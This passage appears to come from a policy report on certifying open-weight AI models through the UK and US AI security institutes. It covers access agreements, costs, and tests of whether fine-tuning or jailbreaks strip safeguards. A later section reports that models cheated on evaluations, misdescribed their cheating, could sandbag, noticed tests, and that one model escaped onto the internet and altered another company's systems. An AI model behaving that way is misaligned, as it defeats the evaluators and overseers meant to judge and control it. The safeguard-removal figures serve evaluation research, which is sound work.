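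Fine-tuning a model through its developer's interface can give an institute enough evidence to fail the model, but rarely enough to pass it. If a few hundred examples sent to the developer's servers remove the model's refusals, an attacker with the weights could do the same on their own hardware. If the refusals survive, the interface may have been too restrictive to remove them. The developer chooses the training method and may limit the number of examples or screen them for dangerous content, whereas an attacker with the weights can use any method, edit individual weights or merge the model with another. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the fine-tuning that developers of closed models offer as generally very limited. Most of the studies it assessed that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals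 needed the weights.

Examiners who have the model file can also establish which model they tested. They can compute the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and print it on the certificate. Anyone who later downloads Larch-3 can check that their copy has the same hash. Examiners working through an interface have to trust the company that the model they are testing is the one it will publish.

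Developers of closed models have good reasons to refuse such deep access. Charnock and colleagues list theft of weights, exposure of design secrets and leaks of the attack methods examiners discover, along with the staff time outside testing takes. They think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised document rooms and non-disclosure agreements.

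An open-weight developer has little reason to worry about theft, since it plans to publish the weights within weeks. It can therefore give examiners the fullest access at much less risk to its business than a closed developer can. A leak could still spoil the launch, and if the model failed its test, a leak would cause the release that the test was meant to prevent, so the institute would need good security of its own.

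Examiners also need time. In the cases that Charnock and colleagues surveyed, examiners had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The test of Larch-3 takes 15 working days, and the examiners need another 15 after Larch retrains the model. Larch would therefore have to hand over the first version at least six weeks before publication, plus the time needed for retraining.

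The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI vaguely calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. This may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues match each phrase to a level of access. On their reading, letting evaluators query a model while giving them minimal information would count as best practice, so a company could meet that standard without letting anyone modify its model. They suggest the highest level, which includes fine-tuning, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result, as it would in certification.

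### What the agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is the second grade of access. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. The announcement also covers "targeted research" but does not mention fine-tuning or handing over weights.

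CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. NIST renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not explain what changed. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the two partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what two parties intend to do and usually can't be enforced in court.

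NIST did not specify how long access would last, what rules would govern publishing results, or how a party could leave an agreement. An institute can advise companies without these terms, but the lack of any one of them could undermine certification. Without a minimum access period, a company could hand over a model a few days before release, leaving the institute little time to test it. If a company could withdraw after seeing an unfavorable draft report and keep the draft private, the public would hear only about the models that passed.

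METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is more open about its terms (METR, 2026). It assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, with ten working days of access through an interface that showed the model's written reasoning. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. These would be poor terms for a certificate, because the applicant would be helping to write it.

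AISI's arrangements are also voluntary, and their details tend to become public one model at a time, as with the short time AISI had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The events of September 2026 tested these arrangements more severely than any written term did.

### How AISI lost access in autumn 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as it had with the pair it switched off in June. Mythos 5.1 again had the looser safeguards and went only to vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also reported that the model had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released.

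AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jones (2026), crediting the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations had the model and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

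AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model. He said AISI kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). AISI's staff could presumably still use Fable 5.1 as customers, but that is the lowest grade of access, and the safeguards would have hidden the abilities that most needed testing.

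A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said that the US government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

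Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House press office did not respond to either outlet.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated these as further models kept from AISI. Neither company confirmed that, and de Zoete's acknowledgement concerned only Mythos 5.1. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, which does not fit easily with the American official's claim of a settled policy. Washington may have finished its own review of Astra in time for AISI to test it afterwards, or the policy may have been newer than the official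 suggested.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic about the report and got no immediate response (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

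Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that access had returned after 17 days. That figure matches the gap between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, so it probably understates the interruption. Mythos 5.1 had been available to customers for 40 days when the Telegraph published its story.

AISI's director said on the record that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed sources, but these include officials of both governments, who had little reason to invent the same story. The claim that the request caused Anthropic's decision is an inference, though a reasonable one given the company's remark about coordinating with the government. Butcher goes too far in writing that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. The evidence for the reversal is weaker because it comes mainly from one newspaper.

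If the reports are right, AISI lost access because of a third party. Anthropic had no known quarrel with AISI, and the American request had no known legal force. The request hardly needed legal force, because it came less than three months after the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The terms of that letter would have covered British civil servants too. By late summer, the companies needed US government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to CNBC's sources, as cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House called participation voluntary.

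A British testing law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it could not exempt an American company from US export controls. The company might then have to keep the model out of Britain until the US government allowed the export. CAISI is in a stronger position with American developers because the September request gave US testers priority.

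If a model's weights are released openly, AISI can download them on publication day like anyone else. The US government could ask the developer to withhold the model from AISI until then. This would only block AISI's access before publication, but a certifier needs access during those weeks.

### Whether open-weight developers take part

No American, European or Chinese open-weight developer is confirmed to have given AISI or CAISI a model before publishing its weights, though some may have done so. OpenAI is the most likely exception, because it had an agreement with CAISI when it published the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, a release that State of AI describes. CAISI has also evaluated unnamed models that remain unreleased, so a developer could have shared a model without public disclosure.

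The joint test of Kimi K3 is the closest thing on record to an examination before a model's weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot launched the model on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, four days before that deadline, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment does not mention any special access from Moonshot. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, whereas they tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off.

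The institutes had enough access to compare Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of other models, but they would have needed the weights to test its tamper resistance. AISI had planned to run its usual cyber tests once Moonshot published the weights, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released the weights after the assessment. There is no sign that the institutes' findings influenced that decision.

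Even if Moonshot had handed over the weights on launch day, a three-week examination would have ended on 6 August, ten days after the promised publication date. The gap between launch and publication is still useful, because a developer that first offers a model through its own servers can earn money and watch for misuse while examiners work on the weights. The developer would therefore lose less from a longer gap than from a delayed launch.

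AISI tested two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using their developers' own services. Once a model's weights are public, no one can deny an institute access to them, and downloading them gives more complete access than any MOU does. The test results can still guide banks and hosting sites, but they come too late to affect whether the model is released.

American developers of open models have had little official encouragement to offer their models for testing earlier, since the government's August framework leaves them out. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse a company from testing, and gives Meta as an example. During a cyber security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered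 another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, 27 days after putting the model on public sale.

Meta also planned to publish the weights of a successor, Muse Spark 1.2, for which a discovery four weeks after publication would come too late. MacCarthy's example supports testing open models before release, but it concerns a model's behaviour during a task, so it doesn't show whether safeguards survive tampering.

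Few open-weight developers seem to do much of this testing themselves. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights and looked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. An institute that requested early access would therefore be asking many of these developers to do something new, whereas AISI's requests to Anthropic or OpenAI add to testing that those companies already do.

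### How well voluntary access has worked

Defenders of the voluntary system can point to the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026. AISI has also found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, according to its parent department's annual report, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The companies gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards off, though no American law required it, and those versions are far more informative to test than the ones customers get.

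CAISI's 40 evaluations may cover fewer than 40 models, because it can test the same model several times, and may include tests after release, which its agreements also cover. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but lists none. A count of vulnerabilities found also does not show how many the companies fixed before launch. Both institutes could answer their critics better by publishing, for each model, the date they received it, the faults they reported and which of those the developer had fixed by release.

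An adviser who tests nine out of ten important models is very useful to a government, but a certifier also has to worry about the tenth. The developer or its government decides which model the examiners miss, and may exclude it because it is unusually capable, so a certifier can't treat it as a backlog, as it could if the model were missed by chance. In September 2026, the model AISI missed had the strongest cyber abilities of any Anthropic had released by then.

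How much this matters depends on the kind of certificate. A voluntary scheme can make access a condition of applying, so Larch would have to hand over the weights of Larch-3 at least six weeks before publication to get a certificate. The institute would need a binding contract instead of an MOU, with a minimum access period, the right to fine-tune the model and the right to publish the result even if Larch withdraws. AISI and CAISI could offer such terms now if their ministers agreed, and the responses would show how many developers want a certificate enough to accept a proper test.

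Under a compulsory scheme, the institute would have to obtain models from developers who would rather not supply them. Voluntary cooperation has worked with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it can't guarantee access to every developer's models. A legal duty could bind a developer with offices or customers in the country, but it would be much harder to enforce against a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for free and sells nothing there.

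## What the institutes' tests can establish about open-weight safeguards

An institute that receives the weights of Larch-3 six weeks before publication still has to run tests that justify certifying the model. The examiners could measure capability, which is what the model can do for someone when no safeguards restrict it. AISI switches off companies' filters to test this when it has permission. They could measure how well the model's shipped safeguards resist people who can only send it messages. Or they could measure tamper resistance, which also covers people who can change the weights.

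The answers can differ widely. An institute that tested only the shipped safeguards of the first Larch-3 would have correctly reported a score of 4%, but people who downloaded the model could soon have been running fine-tuned copies that scored 31%.

If an open-weight model's safeguards can be removed easily, a certifier has to assume that attackers will have access to all of the model's capabilities. A model that cannot help with pathogens even after fine-tuning could therefore pass without refusing any requests, while a more capable model could pass only if its safeguards resisted removal.

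### The tests of July 2026

In July 2026 the institutes published three tests of leading open-weight models. All of them measured capability, and none measured tamper resistance.

| Test | Published | Capability | Shipped safeguards | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 31 days after release | Yes | Yes | No |
| AISI on the gap between open and closed models | About a month after GLM-5.2's release | Yes, cyber only | In passing | No |
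| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 7 days after launch, 4 days before the weights | Yes, cyber only | In passing | No |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the three. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and NIST (2026) posted the results on 17 July. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and compared it mainly with closed American models. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. From this and other tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

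CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's shipped safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the examiners added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (messages written to get past a model's safeguards). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how examiners word their requests, and a certifier that used only openly malicious requests would overestimate the safeguards.

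GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not grade the answers for correctness, so its figures measure how readily the model answers, not how much its answers would help someone trying to grow a pathogen.

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" because they cover only misuse through messages. It says it did not test any version with the built-in safeguards removed, although it had the necessary access, with the weights on its own servers. CAISI wanted to compare Chinese models with American ones, which did not require removing the safeguards, and this is probably why it left out the test.

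AISI's comparison of open and closed models had a similar purpose. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete break-in takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that network as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers tried again.

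The joint test of Kimi K3 was quicker and narrower. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a simulated network break-in, it averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and sets off no alarms, so this result shows a danger to small, badly protected companies more than to banks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

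GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint report published six days later. The institutes do not explain the difference, and it hardly matters when comparing GLM-5.2 with the best models, which score above 50%. But if a certifier had set the pass mark at 22%, the same model would have passed in one report and failed in the other. A certifier would have to specify the software, settings and number of runs in advance, and then show that a second team gets nearly the same score.

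### How long testers need to defeat safeguards

AISI has published more about shipped safeguards than about tamper resistance, mostly from tests of closed models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. The effort required had changed, however. The testers needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. With another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's findings, the speaker said some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

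Hours of expert work are a good unit for a certificate because they directly measure part of the attack budget. But a certificate can soon be out of date if the developer changes the safeguards after the test. In 2026 AISI's staff took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

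Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found some in every round of testing before launch, a few within hours, according to an account of OpenAI's safety documentation by Penligent, a security company. If that is right, a very large search by the developer is weak evidence that an outside team will find nothing.

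Safeguards on closed systems improved largely because companies added layers around the model, such as monitoring programs, and fixed the weaknesses that testers reported. Neither measure protects a downloaded copy, so this progress does not carry over to open-weight models. AISI's testers broke the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on the less well-defended closed models.

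### What it costs to undo a filter

In August 2025, AISI's safeguards researchers rated ways of managing open-weight risks in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. They listed two among the most important: filtering the training data, and audits that give outsiders full access to the model. They warned that an attacker can undo safeguards added after the main training within minutes, using a few dozen examples. Filtering looked better because the model never learns the removed material, so an attacker has to teach it to the model.

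The evidence for filtering came from a project by AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to EleutherAI, they then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on expert-selected papers about biological risks. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments), and they did about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. AISI reports that filtering withstood such attacks more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

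*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack of ten thousand steps takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip, or about $50 at current rental prices. This later study, whose team included several AISI members, assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Both studies can be right, since a safeguard may be ten times better than its rivals and still be cheap to remove.

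Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and barely changed performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size.

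Then the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins it had held back, and checked at intervals whether each had caught up with an unfiltered model of the same size. All of them caught up or came very close. The largest model was the most expensive to fine-tune, taking 12 to 20 hours on one chip and costing $47 to $79. Smaller models recovered faster. The team trained each model only once and tried only one kind of attack, so cheaper attacks may exist. The team also measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and notes that no accepted test connects the two for such models.

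The method is more useful to a certifier than the price, because it directly measures tamper resistance as the amount an attacker must spend to restore a given ability. A certifier couldn't copy it exactly, because the team had an unfiltered version of each filtered model for comparison. Larch has no unfiltered version of Larch-3 and would have to pay for a second training run to make one. The examiners would instead need a fixed standard, such as the 10% limit on the laboratory questions.

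Academics have run similar tests on models that others had already released. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) covers models that read genetic sequences. Developers of these models also rely on filtering. Evo 2, an open-weight model of this kind, was trained without the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses restored part of the missing ability. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them.

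Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a pre-release test of whether a developer's safeguards survive fine-tuning, although AISI wrote in August 2025 that testing a model's worst-case abilities after hostile fine-tuning was "a crucial step for open-weight releases". AISI lists no such test among its publications up to autumn 2026, and both of its filtering studies used models trained for research. CAISI left tampering out of its GLM-5.2 assessment. Either institute may have done this work confidentially.

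### What sixty failed attempts would show

Suppose the institute runs the test, and its examiners fail in all 60 attempts to strip the safeguards from Larch-3. This result puts an upper limit on how often such attempts succeed, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are unbreakable.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, and smaller when *p* is higher, so the examiners can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. To get the limit below 1%, they would need 299 failures in a row, and to get it below 0.1%, nearly 3,000.

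The arithmetic is right, but the result is not very reassuring even if its assumptions hold. If the true rate were 4.9%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and nobody can limit how many attempts a person with the weights makes.

The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the examiners tried six methods ten times each, and a method that fails once nearly always fails again. They then have effectively six results, not 60, and six failures show only that the success rate is below 39%. Sixty attempts with one method would show almost nothing about other methods.

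Attackers also learn as they go. AISI's testers needed over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for the better-defended system in the *Trends Report*. If they had stopped after six, they would have recorded none, however many attempts they had made. Counting those failures would not have helped predict later results, because the testers would by then have known more than when they started.

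A larger budget can also change the result. The largest protein model took at least 12 hours of fine-tuning to recover fully. If an examiner had made sixty runs of five hours each, all of them would have fallen short, and the examiner would have used the formula to report a success rate below 5%. An attacker who paid for 20 hours of fine-tuning would have succeeded with the same method.

Attack methods developed after testing are even harder to allow for, because no sample of today's attacks includes them. GovAI points out that fine-tuning a biological model used to take time and skill, and argues that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves, are changing this. A certificate for Larch-3 might record that two experienced engineers failed to defeat its safeguards in three weeks. That would reassure readers much less once an amateur could have an agent do the engineers'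 work.

A success rate is also the wrong measure when weights are public, because one success is enough. The first person to strip Larch-3's safeguards can upload the altered copy, which everyone else can then use without any skill. The examiners should therefore act as the strongest attacker their resources allow. They could give a strong team a fixed budget, let it change its approach freely, and record how much of the budget it had used when it first succeeded. AISI already reports such figures in hours, and Maiwald and colleagues report them in dollars. If the team uses the whole budget without succeeding, the certificate can record the failure and the size of the budget.

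### Models that cheat or notice the test

Even a well-designed test can give misleading results if the model cheats. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a forbidden or unintended shortcut. In its hacking tests, models looked up solutions on the internet, attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the scoring software for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI regards its figures as minimums because the program it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

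Asking the models whether they had cheated did not help much. They often failed to mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was no more reliable. AISI's staff therefore read the records of its published capability tests by hand, and they believe that no successful cheating has inflated those results. A certifier working to a release date may not have time to do this. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6.

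Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. That is bad for research, but in certification the error is mostly a safe one, because a harmless model might fail and its developer would have good reason to appeal. Cheating also matters more in hacking exercises, where the model acts on real software, than in written questions about virology.

Understating a model's abilities would be a worse error than overstating them. A model can cause this error by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test while retaining the ability being tested. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned about sandbagging unprompted, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search would have missed a model that sandbagged without mentioning it in its written reasoning.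 Disguising a test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a test environment had worked out the institute's name despite the staff's countermeasures.

Examiners who hold the weights have some advantages here. They can train a second program, called a probe, to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. AISI found that probes worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The fine-tuning in a tamper test may also help, because it trains the model to give the answers it might be holding back.

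A dishonest developer is a more ordinary worry. AISI found sandbagging harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had simply told it to underperform. A company that wanted a certificate could train its model this way, then publish instructions for reversing the training. Testing the model's answers alone would not reliably catch this, so the certifier would also need records of how the company trained the model.

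### Certificates that claim less

These tests can't prove a model safe, but a certificate based on them wouldn't have to mislead the public. Certificates in other fields don't claim to prove safety. An American burglary rating of TL-30 means that a safe's door withstood skilled testers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. A British FD30 rating means that a fire door held back a standard test fire for half an hour. Buyers don't take either label to mean that the safe can't be opened or that the door won't burn. They find the labels useful because they know how long a guard or a fire engine takes to arrive.

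A certificate for Larch-3 could be just as modest, stating that a named team, with a stated budget and the methods known in December 2026, did not raise the model's score on the laboratory questions above 10%. AISI has most of the skills to produce such a statement, since it knows how to attack safeguards and has helped to measure what it takes to remove them. It has also done some of the harder work of connecting test scores with real events. In one study, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI has also checked in a laboratory that selected procedures written by models could be carried out. A certifier would need to do the same kind of study with a fine-tuned copy, since an attacker would use that version.

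A safe that resists drilling for half an hour protects a shop because burglars need another half hour for each safe they open. An open-weight model's safeguards only have to be removed once, because the stripped model can then be copied for free. The certifier therefore has to ask how much the richest and most skilled group with a motive would be willing to spend on removing them. By that standard, an honest certifier would fail a safeguard that costs $80 to remove.

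Filters might be harder to undo in larger models. In the protein experiments, the cost of undoing the filter rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the two studies' results suggest that undoing a filter in a model that large would cost between $20,000 and $75,000. That would deter most individuals but hardly any governments or well-funded criminal groups. However, the estimate extrapolates from models several hundred times smaller, and Kimi K3 uses only part of its weights for each word, which could make the attack cheaper. Only an attack on a filtered model of that size would show the actual cost.

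## Staff, money, computing power and time

A thorough tamper test of a very large model could cost several hundred thousand dollars in computing power and occupy a team of specialists for weeks. AISI could afford a number of these tests each year. Whether it could test every model that needed a certificate depends mostly on which models lawmakers decide to cover, because a small change in the rule can multiply their number.

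### What the institutes have to work with

On 14 July, the science department that housed AISI reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). The department's research budget for the four financial years from April 2026 includes £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year. In mid-2026, AISI put its funding at £66 million a year. In late October the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over the same four years, that would raise the average to about £90 million a year.

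Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT in July and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that Lionel Tarassenko warned in the Lords that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, about three generations of leading models, and asked for assurances that AISI could keep up its momentum. AISI was still testing new models in September, so the move did not stop its work.

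Most of AISI's recent job offers pay between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a generous pension. Private companies pay more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that AISI has still brought top technical people into government. They call these people its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. AISI also has priority use of Britain's public AI supercomputer programme, worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't have to rent all its computing power out of its own budget.

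CAISI has much less money of its own than AISI. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to a letter to the House members who oversee spending, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). AISI's £66 million (about $89 million) is nearly nine times as much. The real gap is probably smaller, because other parts of the US government can lend CAISI evaluators. Still, if each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

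CAISI's future funding is also hard to predict. For 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million, but Congress provided $1.85 billion. President Trump's 2027 budget proposed cutting NIST again, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Yet his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

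The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). That would bring CAISI's funding roughly level with AISI's, but even if the draft became law, Congress would have to approve the money separately.

### How many models a rule might cover

MLex (2025) reported that AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and had evaluated more than 30 in total by December 2025. That is roughly 15 a year. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests a similar pace.

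These figures probably overstate how many certificates either institute could issue. Some of the evaluations took only days, and neither institute has published a pre-release tamper test. AISI also chooses what to test, whereas a certifier has to examine whatever developers submit. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, and it could skip a model when its staff were busy.

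Nobody seems to have counted how many open-weight releases a certification rule would cover. The 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues examined work out to about 28 a year, but the researchers did not try to list every family. A family usually contains several sizes, which developers update. Other people also publish altered copies, and hosting sites carry millions of models.

A good tamper test could remove the need to certify most altered copies separately. Suppose examiners use 500 hours of chip time trying to restore Larch-3's missing virology skills and fail. A hospital that fine-tunes a copy for 20 hours on patients' letters is very unlikely to restore those skills by accident. The rule could exempt copies whose makers used less chip time than the examiners did, and require a new certificate only for bigger changes or for training on dangerous biology. People who strip safeguards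 on purpose would not apply for a certificate anyway.

### A worked example of the queue

Suppose a government sets up a certification office with four teams of eight specialists (all figures in this example are invented). Each application takes a team eight weeks: three to attack the model, three to attack the developer's retrained version, and two to prepare the tests, check the results and write them up. A team that works 48 weeks a year can therefore finish six applications, and the office can finish 24.

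The table shows how the office would cope with four versions of the rule if applications arrived at random times and each took exactly eight weeks of work.

| Models that need a certificate | Applications a year | What happens with four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Only those close to the best open-weight models | 12 | Testing starts after about two working days, on average |
| Somewhat weaker models too | 20 | Testing starts after about four weeks, on average |
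| Every major new family | 30 | The backlog grows by 6 models a year |
| Every size and update in those families | 150 | The backlog grows by 126 models a year |

With 20 applications a year, the office has spare capacity, but developers still wait a month because applications bunch. At 22 applications, the average wait would be about ten weeks. Real launches probably bunch more than random ones, since companies respond to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September.

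The capability threshold therefore matters more than the number of teams. Doubling the staff would let the office handle 48 applications a year, while moving from the strictest version of the rule in the table to the loosest would cut the workload by more than 90%.

If the office must examine every model above a fixed level of ability, such as giving useful answers to a tenth of the virology questions, its workload will grow each year as smaller and cheaper models improve. Examining only models close to the current best would keep the number manageable, but next year the office would ignore models as dangerous as those it examines now. Lawmakers who care about the danger should prefer the fixed level and expect to pay for more teams.

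Even without a queue, eight weeks of work would not fit into the 30 days that the American order of June 2026 allows for its voluntary review. The first attack and a hurried report might fit, but the second attack would not. With 20 applications a year, the average wait before work began would use up nearly all of the 30 days. Putting two teams on one model might cut the work to five weeks, but it would use ten weeks of team time per model instead of eight, so the office would finish about 19 applications a year instead of 24.

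### The halt at AISI in 2026

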